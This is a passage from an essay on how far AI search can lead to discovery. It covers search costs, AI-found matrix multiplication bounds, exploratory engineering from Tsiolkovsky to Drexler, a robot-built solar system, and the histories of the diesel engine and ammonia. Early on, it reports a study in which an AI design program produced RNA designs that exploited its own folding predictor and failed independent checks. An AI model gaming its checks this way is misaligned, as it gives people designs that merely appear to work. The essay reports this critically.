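But if the effect of each setting on the yield doesn't depend on the others, the searcher needs only one starting test and nine more for each setting, or 91 in all, which takes less than four days. If settings also interact in pairs, but not in larger groups, 3,736 well-chosen tests are enough to predict every combination (ignoring measurement errors), which takes about five months. If exactly one combination works and all the others give nothing, as with a combination lock, the searcher will need about five billion tests on average,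 even though the space is the same size in all three cases.

The difficulty of a search also depends on how long each test takes, so a large space can be easier to search than a small one. A computer that can check a thousand designs a second will get through all ten billion in 116 days, even without any information about their structure. Testing just 500 catalysts for a thousand hours each, in a single reactor, would take 57 years.

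The test used to judge designs also has to be reliable. Suppose one design in a million is good, and a quick test passes every good design but also one bad design in a hundred. About 10,000 bad designs then pass for each good one, and searching for longer doesn't improve that ratio. The ratio gets worse if the machine learns from the test, because it can learn to produce bad designs that pass.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, measured this with RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines how it folds. Their program designed sequences for 60 target shapes and improved them using software that predicts folding. Its designs for 43 of the shapes passed that software's test, but only one of the 60 passed when the team required three predictors to agree. For the same 43 shapes, a predictor that the program had never used confirmed 26 designs from a conventional method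 but only two from the program, so the strictness of the test doesn't fully explain the failure. The three predictors share some of their data on RNA, and nobody made the molecules, so even the one design that passed might fail in a test tube.

Chen and colleagues also had AI models write design procedures, and studied two of them closely. On shapes that both the AI-written and human-written procedures could solve, these two produced designs that passed an outside predictor's check 29% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the human-written one, and they needed far fewer calls to the folding software. This suggests that machines can make real progress when their designs face a test they can't cheat, but someone has to provide that test.

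### Matrix multiplication

Mathematics has the best way to check answers. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof line by line and rejects any step that doesn't follow. It is fast and almost never wrong, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

The strongest recent example concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns the ordinary way takes about n³ arithmetic operations, because the answer has n² entries and each is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid can be divided into four blocks, each of those into four more, and so on, and the reduction compounds at each level. For grids with 1,024 rows, the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million.

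Matrix multiplication is a good example of structure shrinking a search. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams says that it is hard for a person to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best method, but that a fast method for small matrices also gives one for large matrices.

Strassen's method lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from 3 to about 2.81, and decades of further work lowered it to about 2.371. The goal is 2, according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). The exponent can't be lower because just writing down the answer takes n² steps.

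In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication can be brought as close as you like to 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) re-proves the result and gives an explicit method, which gets several polynomial products from fewer multiplications. To multiply a polynomial A by four others, P₁ to P₄, you multiply A by P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄. If you shift the second result by one place and the third by two, then add all three, everything cancels except AP₁ and a shifted copy of AP₄. If the polynomials are short enough, these two don't overlap, so you can read off AP₁ and work out the rest, which gives you four products from three multiplications. With more polynomials, there is a gap between the two remaining products, and part of another product fits into it. Pass builds on a three-for-one version of this trick in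 OpenAI's proof.

On 24 November OpenAI released the model's proof that no method can do better. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, states that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, even if additions are free. The Lean version of the proof covers methods that don't use division. The proof relies on a different task, checking lists for repeated entries. A faster way of multiplying matrices would let a computer check many lists with less work than the task requires. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving any limit with an exponent above 2.

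People who expected a better method before 2026 were right, although they couldn't describe it. The exponent did not reach 2, though some people had expected it to.

### What the proof says about novelty

There are infinitely many possible proofs, so nobody can list them all. A program that printed every text and ran each one through Lean would eventually find any proof that Lean accepts, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe. The OpenAI model's achievement was to pick out one of the few promising routes through a problem that experts had worked on for 57 years.

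That is difficult to reconcile with the affordance argument. Roli and colleagues use mathematics as one of their examples. They hold that a mathematician's insight is not algorithmic, but that proofs are deductions, which algorithms can do. Either an algorithm had the insight needed to find this proof, or finding it took only deduction. If deduction was enough, it can yield a method that generations of experts missed, and it isn't clear why a manufacturer should want anything more.

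To assess how new the ideas are, Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, had an AI system compare the methods in 38 groups of OpenAI's mathematical papers with earlier work. The system rated the argument for 9/4 as new for a proof of this kind, but found that part of it follows a template that two researchers had published earlier in 2026 and that the paper doesn't cite. Many of the other results came from applying established methods in new settings, and Xie found no new theory comparable to the great theories of modern mathematics. Much human invention also recombines existing ideas, so this hardly counts against machines, but it does suggest that they benefit greatly from what people have already written.

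One episode gives Jaeger and colleagues some support. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another important result in the November paper. It was a limit on how small a circuit for checking lists can be, a kind of limit researchers had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. People recognized that the result mattered, which a proof checker could not have done because it only confirms that steps are valid.

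### Why chemistry is harder to judge

A mathematical problem, like a chess position, contains all the facts needed to solve it, whereas a catalyst designer may still have to measure some. Catalysts also wear out, unlike correct proofs.

Mathematicians can also count a method as a success even if it has no practical use. Pass calls his method "galactic", meaning that it has so much fixed overhead that it would save work only on impossibly large matrices. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* therefore tells readers not to expect faster computers. A methanol process that was economical only in an impossibly large plant would be worthless to a manufacturer.

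Above all, chemistry has no check that is both fast and reliable, as Lean is for mathematical proofs. A machine that searches millions of catalysts with a fast, approximate calculation may find the ones on which the calculation is most wrong, much as Chen's program did with RNA. Reactor tests are reliable, but they are too slow to check more than a few of the designs that pass the calculation.

Engineers can test solutions to some industrial problems quickly and reliably. They can time software in seconds, which helps explain why data centres already run methods found by AI. They can also quickly simulate new arrangements of familiar equipment, such as heat exchangers. AI's success in mathematics is a reasonable guide to what machines might find for problems like these, but a much weaker guide to whether they might find new catalysts.

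## Machines designed on paper before they could be built

Nobody can test a machine before it can be built, but people have sometimes worked out from known physics what such a machine could do, and engineers later proved them right. These cases are the best historical evidence that reasoning can be decades ahead of experiment. They also give some idea of how much reasoning leaves for builders to discover.

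### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. It uses known physics to analyse devices that nobody can build yet, to find out what is possible. Excerpts from his book *Radical Abundance*, collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, give three rules: explore systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer.

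The rule about current science excludes a lot. Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes a passage in which Drexler rejects any device that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994) excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts because they would need a scientific advance, not just better engineering.

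An engineer designing a product for sale wants high performance at low cost, and may rely on an effect that nobody fully understands. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) explains that an exploratory engineer avoids such effects, chooses simple designs that are easy to analyse, and leaves large margins for error. The result is a lower bound on what future technology can do. It indicates that a machine at least this good is possible, but not when anyone will build one or how much the development will cost.

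Drexler, quoted by Farnam Street, advises that if a prediction might be wrong by 10%, the engineer should add a 50% margin and move on. For a beam that has to carry 10 tonnes, the engineer would specify a calculated strength of 15 tonnes. If the true strength is 10% lower, the beam still carries 13.5 tonnes.

Exploratory engineering is better suited to machinery than to new chemistry. A small error in calculating a weight or strength causes a small error in the result. For a catalyst, a modest error in an energy barrier can make the predicted speed of a reaction wrong by a factor of thousands, and nobody can afford to build a reactor thousands of times larger to allow for that.

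Drexler also argues that more alternatives make scientists less certain but engineers more confident. If zoologists have three rival theories of an elephant's ancestry, at least two are wrong, and a fourth plausible theory adds to the doubt. Car makers with three promising suspension designs need only one to work, so a fourth improves their chances. Suppose each of the three designs has a 60% chance of working and they would fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6%, which leaves a 94% chance that at least one works. But if all three depend on the same doubtful spring, they will all fail if it does, and the chance of success may be no better than 60%.

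### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a paper on rockets, which appears in his *Selected Works* (2006) as "Investigation of World Spaces by Reactive Vehicles". According to EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel*, he had presented the work in 1898, but its technical nature helped delay publication, and few people reacted when it came out.

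A rocket moves forwards by throwing gas backwards. When a small mass of gas dm leaves at speed u, the rest of the rocket, with mass m, gains a speed of u × dm/m. Adding up these gains from the full mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives the rocket equation:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

The energy in the fuel limits the exhaust speed. Burning hydrogen and oxygen releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that energy became motion of the exhaust, ½u² would equal 13.4 million, and the exhaust speed u would be about 5,180 metres per second. Gunpowder releases about 3 million joules per kilogram, which gives at most 2,450 metres per second. Escaping from the Earth takes about 11,200 metres per second, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb.

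| Fuel | Exhaust speed (m/s) | Launch mass for each kilogram that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, perfect engine | 5,180 | 8.7 kg |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, good modern engine | 4,400 | 13 kg |
| Gunpowder, perfect engine | 2,450 | 97 kg |
| Gunpowder, ordinary rocket | 800 | 1.2 million kg |

Energy calculations can also mislead. A kilogram needs about 63 million joules to escape from the Earth, nearly five times what a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen releases. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton used a similar calculation to dismiss the idea of shooting a rocket at the Moon, because the explosive held too little energy to carry its own weight there. But a rocket burns and expels most of its fuel on the way, so the energy from many kilograms of fuel can go into lifting one kilogram.

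The equation also shows why large rockets drop parts on the way up. Reaching a low orbit takes a speed change of about 9,400 metres per second, including typical losses. With an exhaust speed of 4,400 metres per second, a 100-tonne rocket would arrive weighing 100 ÷ e^(9,400/4,400), or 11.8 tonnes. If its tanks, engines and frame weigh 12 tonnes, it can't reach orbit even with no cargo.

The same rocket could instead have two stages, each supplying half the speed, with structure again making up 12% of the mass at the start of each burn. The first burn would reduce 100 tonnes to 34.4. Dropping the empty stage would leave 22.4 tonnes, and the second burn would reduce that to 7.7, of which 2.7 is structure and 5 is cargo. Tsiolkovsky worked out such "rocket trains" in 1929.

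In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, Drexler says that early rocket designers understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, but nobody yet had the metalworking techniques and engineering experience to build such vehicles. Builders also had to learn how to pump extremely cold liquids, stop the nozzle from melting and keep the fuel burning steadily. Engineers on the Moon programme were still working on steady burning in the 1960s, when they set off small bombs inside engines to see whether the flame would become steady again.

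A German V-2 rocket reached space 41 years after the paper, but it burned alcohol instead of hydrogen and fell back to Earth without entering orbit. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after the paper, and a hydrogen-fuelled rocket first flew successfully after 60 years.

Tsiolkovsky was right about gunpowder, but his conclusion didn't apply to every solid fuel. In 1961 an American rocket with four solid-fuel stages put a satellite into orbit. One good design can prove that something is possible, but proving that no solid fuel could reach orbit would have meant ruling out fuels nobody had yet made.

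### Clarke's satellites

In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for his science fiction, proposed relaying radio signals around the world from three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator. To do that, a satellite has to circle the Earth in exactly the time the Earth takes to turn once. Gravity has to supply the acceleration that keeps it on its circle:

GM/r² = 4π²r/T², so r³ = GM × T²/4π²

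Here r is the distance from the Earth's centre, T is the time for one turn, and GM measures the strength of the Earth's gravity. GM equals the acceleration at the surface times the square of the Earth's radius, or 9.82 × (6,371,000)², which is 3.99 × 10¹⁴. The Earth turns once relative to the stars in 86,164 seconds, about four minutes less than a day. The distance is therefore about 42,160 kilometres from the Earth's centre, or 35,800 kilometres above the equator.

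The number of satellites needed follows from geometry. From that height, a satellite can see about 81 degrees around the equator in each direction. Two satellites cover at most 325 of the equator's 360 degrees, but three cover the whole equator with plenty of overlap. Only the regions around the poles stay out of sight.

Epoch AI puts Clarke about 19 years ahead of the first use, in 1964. He had an easier start than Tsiolkovsky because the V-2 had already flown. He calculated the right height, but he expected crews to live on the satellites and maintain the equipment, which then used fragile glass valves. The transistor and the practical solar cell, both invented within the next ten years, made it possible to do without crews.

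| Design | What calculation settled | What builders had to find out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled rocket (1903) | Speed gained from a given fuel and mass ratio; the advantage of hydrogen and oxygen | Pumps, cooling, steady burning, steering, light tanks | 41 years to space, 54 to orbit |
| Relay satellites (1945) | Height, speed and number of satellites; a signal delay of about a quarter of a second | Launchers, long-lasting electronics, power supply, staying in position | 19 years |

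In both cases the main result follows from a short equation and a few well-measured numbers. Neither machine had to be cheap, because governments paid for the first rockets and nothing else could do what they did. A new way of making methanol would have to compete with plants that already make it at a low price, and neither Tsiolkovsky's equation nor Clarke's helps to determine whether it could.

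### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's best-known design is still disputed. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that the ability to design proteins would lead to machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described what such machinery might do, and *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied the calculations. He imagined small factories that build products from individual molecules, including parts for more factories.

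Drexler's argument starts from living cells, whose molecular machines build proteins according to instructions in the genes. This shows that programmable construction at the molecular scale is possible. He then proposes much stiffer machines, built largely from diamond-like materials. An arm would hold a molecule by its stable end and press the reactive end against a chosen spot, where it would bond.

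Heat makes everything at this scale shake, which can make the arm miss its target. If the arm acts like a spring of stiffness s, heat typically moves its tip off target by √(k_B × T/s), where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre moves by about 0.064 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip would be closer to the wrong site about 5% of the time. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, it would move by only 0.02 nanometres and miss less than once in a billion attempts. A designer who isn't sure how stiff the arm will be can make it thicker, and therefore stiffer.

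*Nanosystems* then covers friction, radiation damage and errors, followed by bearings, gears, motors and mechanical computers, and finally a factory that joins small blocks into larger ones. It also works backwards from this factory to simpler machines that operate in liquid. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler estimates that raw materials and energy would cost about twenty cents per "effective" kilogram, meaning enough of the new, lighter product to do the work of a kilogram of today's materials. The estimate doesn't include the cost of inventing the factory.

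The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). A year earlier, he had said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

Smalley made two main objections. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the one being placed, so controlling it would take many tiny fingers, and there isn't room for them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and the atom they carried might stick to them.

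Drexler replied that his design would guide whole molecules into position, much as enzymes do, rather than grip single atoms with fingers. In their public exchange of 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials that industry uses, and that pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure that they react in the right way. Drexler said that he meant cells only as proof that molecular machines can work, and that his factories would operate without water. *The Drexler-Smalley Debate*, a scholarly analysis, says the basic disagreement is over whether such an assembler is compatible with accepted principles of physics and chemistry.

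Experiments had already weakened the claim that assembling things from individual atoms and molecules is impossible. In 1999 two researchers used a microscope tip to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, and in 2003 another group removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force. But these demonstrations were slow and used carefully prepared surfaces. A factory would have to repeat many different reactions at high speed with hardly any errors.

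Freitas and Merkle think the best reason to believe in assemblers is that there are so many possible designs, which is the argument Drexler makes about car suspensions. The argument is good for bearings and gears, where one shape can replace another. It is less convincing for the whole factory, because nearly every version depends on placing reactive molecules reliably, so different versions may well fail for the same reason.

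In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (Soft Machines), the physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove molecular machines are possible. But he has long argued that cells work on different principles from miniature gearboxes. The parts of a cell are soft and sticky and use the constant jostling of water molecules, so the success of cells is only limited evidence that stiff machines would work in a vacuum.

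The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the question in 2006. According to the biographical article *K. Eric Drexler*, they concluded that people could calculate what such systems might achieve but couldn't predict it with confidence. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. Drexler, writing for the Oxford Martin School in 2013, called the assessment favourable. That is a generous reading, since the reviewers found no fatal error but declined to rely on the calculations.

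Robin Hanson, an economist, accepts far more of the physics than Smalley did. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, he expects little in *Nanosystems* to be very wrong, but he complains that Drexler gives no argument for expecting the technology to arrive suddenly. Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. Drexler wrote in 2013 that the path would not be short, but he expected the later stages to go very fast. One reader objected that Hanson's estimate assumed human minds would do the work.

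By 2026 nobody had built an assembler, and molecular technology had developed mostly in other directions. Drexler's early bet on proteins did much better. According to Drexler and Pamlin, scientists had assumed they would have to predict how natural proteins fold before they could design new ones. But a designer can choose proteins that fold easily. In 2003 researchers made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, 17 years before AlphaFold could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins. Designed proteins now have uses in medicine and research, but they haven't led to diamond-like machinery.

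### Forgotten designs

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are famous because their ideas worked, so their successes don't show how reliable exploratory engineering is. Ten famous successes could have come from a dozen people who published careful designs for machines that could not yet be built, which would make the method very reliable, or from two hundred, which would mean it usually fails.

One well-known failure is a fusion reactor that two British physicists tried to patent in 1946, which would have squeezed a ring of hot gas with a magnetic field. The fusion reactions were real, but experimenters later found that the gas twisted and hit the walls almost at once. Drexler's rules would probably have excluded the design, because nobody understood hot gases of this kind well enough. But that is easier to see in hindsight, and inventors don't always know which parts of their subject they misunderstand.

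Other designs were sound but went unbuilt for decades. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine, in 1821, and had detailed plans for a programmable computer by 1834, but neither machine was finished in his lifetime. Historians built a complete Difference Engine in 1991, and it worked. Freitas and Merkle report that a committee of British scientists considered the programmable computer in 1878 and understood what it could do, but advised against building it because the plans were incomplete and nobody knew whether it would work in practice or what it would cost.

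Freitas and Merkle argue that people could have built a programmable computer in the 1850s from the electrical switches used in telegraphs. Konrad Zuse built one from about 2,600 such switches in 1941. If they are right, Babbage's mistake was to consider only mechanical parts. A machine intelligence that compared many more alternatives might avoid that mistake, though it would still need someone to pay for what it designed.

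Babbage's case also shows why such designs are hard to judge. A claim that a machine is possible, with no date attached, isn't disproved by the fact that nobody has built it. Until Babbage's Difference Engine was built in 1991, a sceptic could have listed it among the failures.

Nobody seems to have compiled a systematic record of paper designs that includes the failures. Epoch AI says that futurists' forecasts in general have a decent record, but gives no figures. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel later judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. These results are only indirect evidence about exploratory engineering, because Kahn and Wiener were predicting what people would actually build and use by a certain date.

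### Adding assumptions about AI

No one could have calculated from Tsiolkovsky's equation that the first spaceflight was 41 years away. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers estimate such delays for a world with advanced AI. They would choose one technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate the time or resources needed. The technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. Researchers might assume that the AI can replace any remote worker while running on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and then specify the number of AI workers, their speed and the physical equipment they control.

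Epoch AI also suggests varying the assumptions to see how the answer changes. For example, a single reactor would need 57 years to run the 500 catalyst tests of 1,000 hours each. With 100 reactors, AI workers could run the tests in five rounds over about seven months and use each round to plan the next. With 500 reactors, they could run all the tests at once and finish in six weeks, but they couldn't use the results of one test to plan another.

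Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such a study, by Damon Binder, a researcher trained in physics. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), he asks how quickly a solar power system could produce enough energy to build another like it if robots did all the work. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs his to last one year.

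The panel is a thin plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 million joules to make. At a sunny site, it receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night. It converts 25% of this to electricity, or 50 watts, and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. It generates the energy used to make it in 4.1 million ÷ 40 seconds, or about 1.2 days.

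Cables, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raise the payback time to about 10 days. If all the output went into building more of the system, capacity could double in about a week. Including the energy needed to build the factories lengthens that to 13 days, and allowing for processing and construction time makes it 16. Even with a twelve-day transport delay at every link in the supply chain, all of Binder's designs double within about a month.

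Binder conservatively assumes that making each material takes as much energy as it does in industry today, which is about three times the theoretical minimum for the whole system. His caution is reasonable, since every attempt to replace the old, energy-intensive process for making titanium has failed. Even if his figures were three times too low, the payback time would be only a month.

He is less cautious about the components. Manufacturers don't yet make these perovskite panels on a large scale, and one of the battery catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while the design needs it to last a year. If it fails, simpler catalysts could replace it, and the battery would return about 50% of its stored energy instead of 55%. The overall conclusion is more believable because this fallback loses so little efficiency.

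Binder developed the power system with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and used Claude Opus 4.8 to work out the lightest factories that could build it. So AI systems can already help with exploratory engineering, at least when a person chooses the problem and most of the parts have known properties. Nobody has built the power system, so the design is not yet evidence that the AI systems' calculations are right.

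Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder limits the result to energy. He thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might hold growth back more, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, but he finds them harder to reason about from first principles.

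## Industrial processes that began in theory and were finished by trial

Binder's solar power system exists only on paper, so nobody knows what its builders would have to change. The changes are on record for several older inventions. The diesel engine, synthetic ammonia, the nuclear reactor and optical fibre all began with someone working out from physics what ought to be possible, and each then took years of experiment. Unlike the first rockets and satellites, most of them also had to compete on cost with something customers could already buy.

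### Diesel's engine

*Diesel*, Rae's review of a biography, describes how the German engineer Rudolf Diesel became excited as a student by the idea of an engine as efficient as physics allows. An engine that takes in heat at 800°C and gives off waste heat at 20°C has a Carnot limit of 1 − 293/1,073, which means it can turn at most 73% of the heat into work. To reach that limit, it has to take in all its heat at the top temperature. An ordinary gas engine doesn't, because its fuel releases much of its heat while the gas is still warming up.

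EBSCO's *Rudolf Diesel* describes Diesel's solution. The piston first compresses plain air until compression alone heats it to the highest temperature in the cycle. The engine then adds a little fuel, which the hot air ignites. As the piston moves back, the expanding air would normally cool, but the burning fuel supplies just enough heat to keep the temperature steady. In his 1892 patent application, Diesel called this constant-temperature combustion the essence of his invention, and he published the full theory in a book a year later.

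The plan for the diesel engine required pressures of 250 to 300 times atmospheric pressure and far more air in the cylinder than the fuel needed to burn, according to *Chasing greater efficiency with the Diesel engine*, an article in Accelleron's company magazine.

It was also very sensitive to friction and leaks, as a short calculation shows. If the air behaves as an ideal gas and the pressure peaks at 250 atmospheres, a perfect engine of this kind takes in 301 kJ of heat per kilogram of air and delivers 219 kJ of work, which is the promised 73%. But to deliver those 219 kJ, the expanding air has to do 861 kJ of work on the piston, because the piston does 642 kJ of work on the air to compress it again. If friction and leaks waste a tenth of both amounts, the engine loses 150 kJ and its efficiency falls to 23%. If they waste 15%, the engine can't keep itself turning.

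Diesel gave up constant-temperature combustion. He used much lower pressures and burned more fuel in each charge of air, which let the temperature rise during combustion. This lowered the theoretical efficiency but produced far more work per stroke, so friction took a smaller share of it. He kept the idea of igniting the fuel by compression alone. Compressing air to about 35 atmospheres heats it to roughly 530°C, hot enough to ignite oil. The German patent office had already narrowed his sweeping claims to ignition by high compression, with the slow addition of fuel, according to *Rudolf Diesel 2*, a page on a motoring website.

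DieselNet's *Early History of the Diesel Engine* dates the start of Diesel's work to 1885 and the engine's main development to 1893–1897. According to *First Diesel engine*, the engine he presented on 28 January 1897 stood three metres high, delivered 20 horsepower and turned 27% of the fuel's heat into work, about twice as much as a gas engine. That was still far below 73%. Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* (1969) fairly describes him as having failed to reach the Carnot ideal with an engine that went on to power most heavy transport.

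Carnot's formula was correct, but Diesel aimed for the highest efficiency of a frictionless engine instead of the most useful work from a real one. Engineers already knew roughly how much work friction wasted, so a more careful reasoner could have found this mistake before anyone cast a cylinder. By contrast, Diesel had to work out in the workshop how to get a fine spray of oil into highly compressed air.

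### Why ammonia needs high pressure

For a century before Fritz Haber took up the problem, chemists tried to combine nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) reports that they took out several patents, none of which worked. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist in Germany, believed he had succeeded. Carl Bosch, then a young chemist at BASF, repeated the experiment and found that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron catalyst.

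These chemists didn't know how much ammonia they could expect. When nitrogen and hydrogen react, some of the ammonia breaks up again, and at equilibrium it breaks up as fast as it forms. A catalyst gets the gas to equilibrium sooner but doesn't change how much ammonia it then contains. For the usual mixture of one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen, the share of ammonia at equilibrium, x, follows from

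x/(1 − x)² = 0.325 × K × P

Here P is the pressure in atmospheres and K is a number that depends only on the temperature. While x is small, doubling the pressure doubles the share of ammonia, because four volumes of gas combine into two and higher pressure favours the side of the reaction that takes up less room.

Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol confirmed this by experiment. At 700°C they found about 0.022% ammonia at ordinary pressure in 1907, and 0.654% at 30 atmospheres in 1908, which is almost exactly thirty times as much. They fitted their results with the formula log K = 12,800/(4.571 × T) − 6.06, where T is the absolute temperature. The formula gives these shares of ammonia at equilibrium:

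| Temperature | 1 atmosphere | 30 atmospheres | 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400°C | 0.41% | 10% | 35% |
| 500°C | 0.12% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 600°C | 0.05% | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| 700°C | 0.02% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The rows below 700°C are extrapolations, and Haber extrapolated from the formula in the same way. The column for ordinary pressure shows that even a perfect catalyst would have produced only a trace of ammonia at the temperatures where the known catalysts worked, which explains the century of failure. No known catalyst was fast enough at lower temperatures, so the remaining option was to raise the pressure. Johnson reports that Haber and Le Rossignol expected about 8% ammonia at roughly 600°C and 200 atmospheres, and set out to build an apparatus for those conditions.

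### Nernst's wrong constant

Haber measured his figures and used some thermodynamics to connect them. Walther Nernst, a more senior physical chemist, came much closer to working from first principles. In 1906 he proposed what became the third law of thermodynamics, which chemists can use to calculate an equilibrium from measurements of heat, without running the reaction.

In 1905 Haber published his first result, 0.012% ammonia at about 1,020°C. When Nernst applied his theory to ammonia, he calculated that the mixture would contain that much only at about 620°C, so a plant would make less ammonia at any given temperature than Haber supposed. In 1907, after new measurements, Haber reported 0.0048% at 1,000°C, closer to the 0.0032% that Nernst reported that year for the same temperature.

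Nernst was right that Haber's first figure was too high, but partly by luck. His formula included a constant for hydrogen, which he first took to be 2.2 and corrected to 1.6 in 1909. The reaction uses three molecules of hydrogen for every two of ammonia, so the correction raises the predicted share of ammonia by a factor of 10^(3 × 0.6 ÷ 2), or about eight. Haber later pointed out that with the right constant, and everything else unchanged, Nernst would have called Haber's estimate too low.

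Nernst's experiments had a different fault, in that the gas probably never reached equilibrium. His team started with nitrogen and hydrogen and measured how much ammonia formed over platinum, which turned out to be a poor catalyst. Haber also ran the reaction backwards, starting with ammonia and letting it break up. If both routes lead to the same mixture, that mixture is almost certainly at equilibrium.

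Early calculations nearly discouraged everyone from trying to manufacture ammonia from its elements. Haber concluded in 1905 that the equilibrium would remain unfavourable even at high pressure. Nernst told a meeting in Hamburg in 1907 that Haber's old figures might have justified an attempt, but that the true yields were about three times smaller. He was less pessimistic in private, having signed a contract with the company Griesheim-Elektron the year before to investigate the process. A yield of a few per cent per pass is no great obstacle if the unreacted gas is recycled, as in a methanol plant.

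### The catalyst and the burst tubes

On 2 July 1909, Haber and Le Rossignol showed visitors from BASF a small apparatus that made liquid ammonia continuously for several hours, using osmium and uranium as catalysts. The osmium patent, quoted by Today in Science History, gives a yield of 8% at 175 atmospheres and about 550°C. The equilibrium yield under those conditions is about 10% by Haber's formula, so a better catalyst could have raised the yield by only a couple of percentage points.

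But osmium was useless to a manufacturer. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalls that the world had only a few kilograms of it, and that traces of oxygen or water ruined the uranium. BASF needed a cheap, hard-wearing catalyst, and thermodynamics did not indicate which substance would work. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch therefore organised a search by trial, for which BASF built 24 small test reactors and ran them day and night for years.

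Most of the famous 20,000 trials came after Mittasch's team had found a good catalyst. Bosch counts 20,000 separate tests, while Johnson gives more than 20,000 materials and mixtures, at a rate of 50 to 100 a week. Mittasch could show a mixed catalyst about as good as osmium in January 1910, only six months after Haber's demonstration. Even at 100 a week, his team would have tried fewer than 3,000 materials by then. The remaining tests went into improving the catalyst, checking how long it lasted and learning what poisoned it.

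The best catalyst was porous iron with small amounts of alumina and alkali. Chemists had been trying iron since Ostwald, and Haber wrote to BASF in 1910 that his laboratory had tested pure iron hundreds of times, but that iron turned out to work when impure. He had used pure materials because good experimental practice called for them. Mittasch's team later understood that the additives stop the iron's fine structure from collapsing, but they had only a rough idea of this when they began.

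Meanwhile, Bosch built two larger steel reactor tubes and housed them in reinforced concrete, but both burst after 80 hours. He first suspected nitrogen, because chemists knew it could make iron brittle, but analysis found none in the damaged steel. Under the microscope, he saw that the carbon-bearing part of the steel had disappeared and that cracks ran through the rest. Hot hydrogen had entered the metal and reacted with the carbon to form methane, which was trapped at very high pressure and split the steel from inside.

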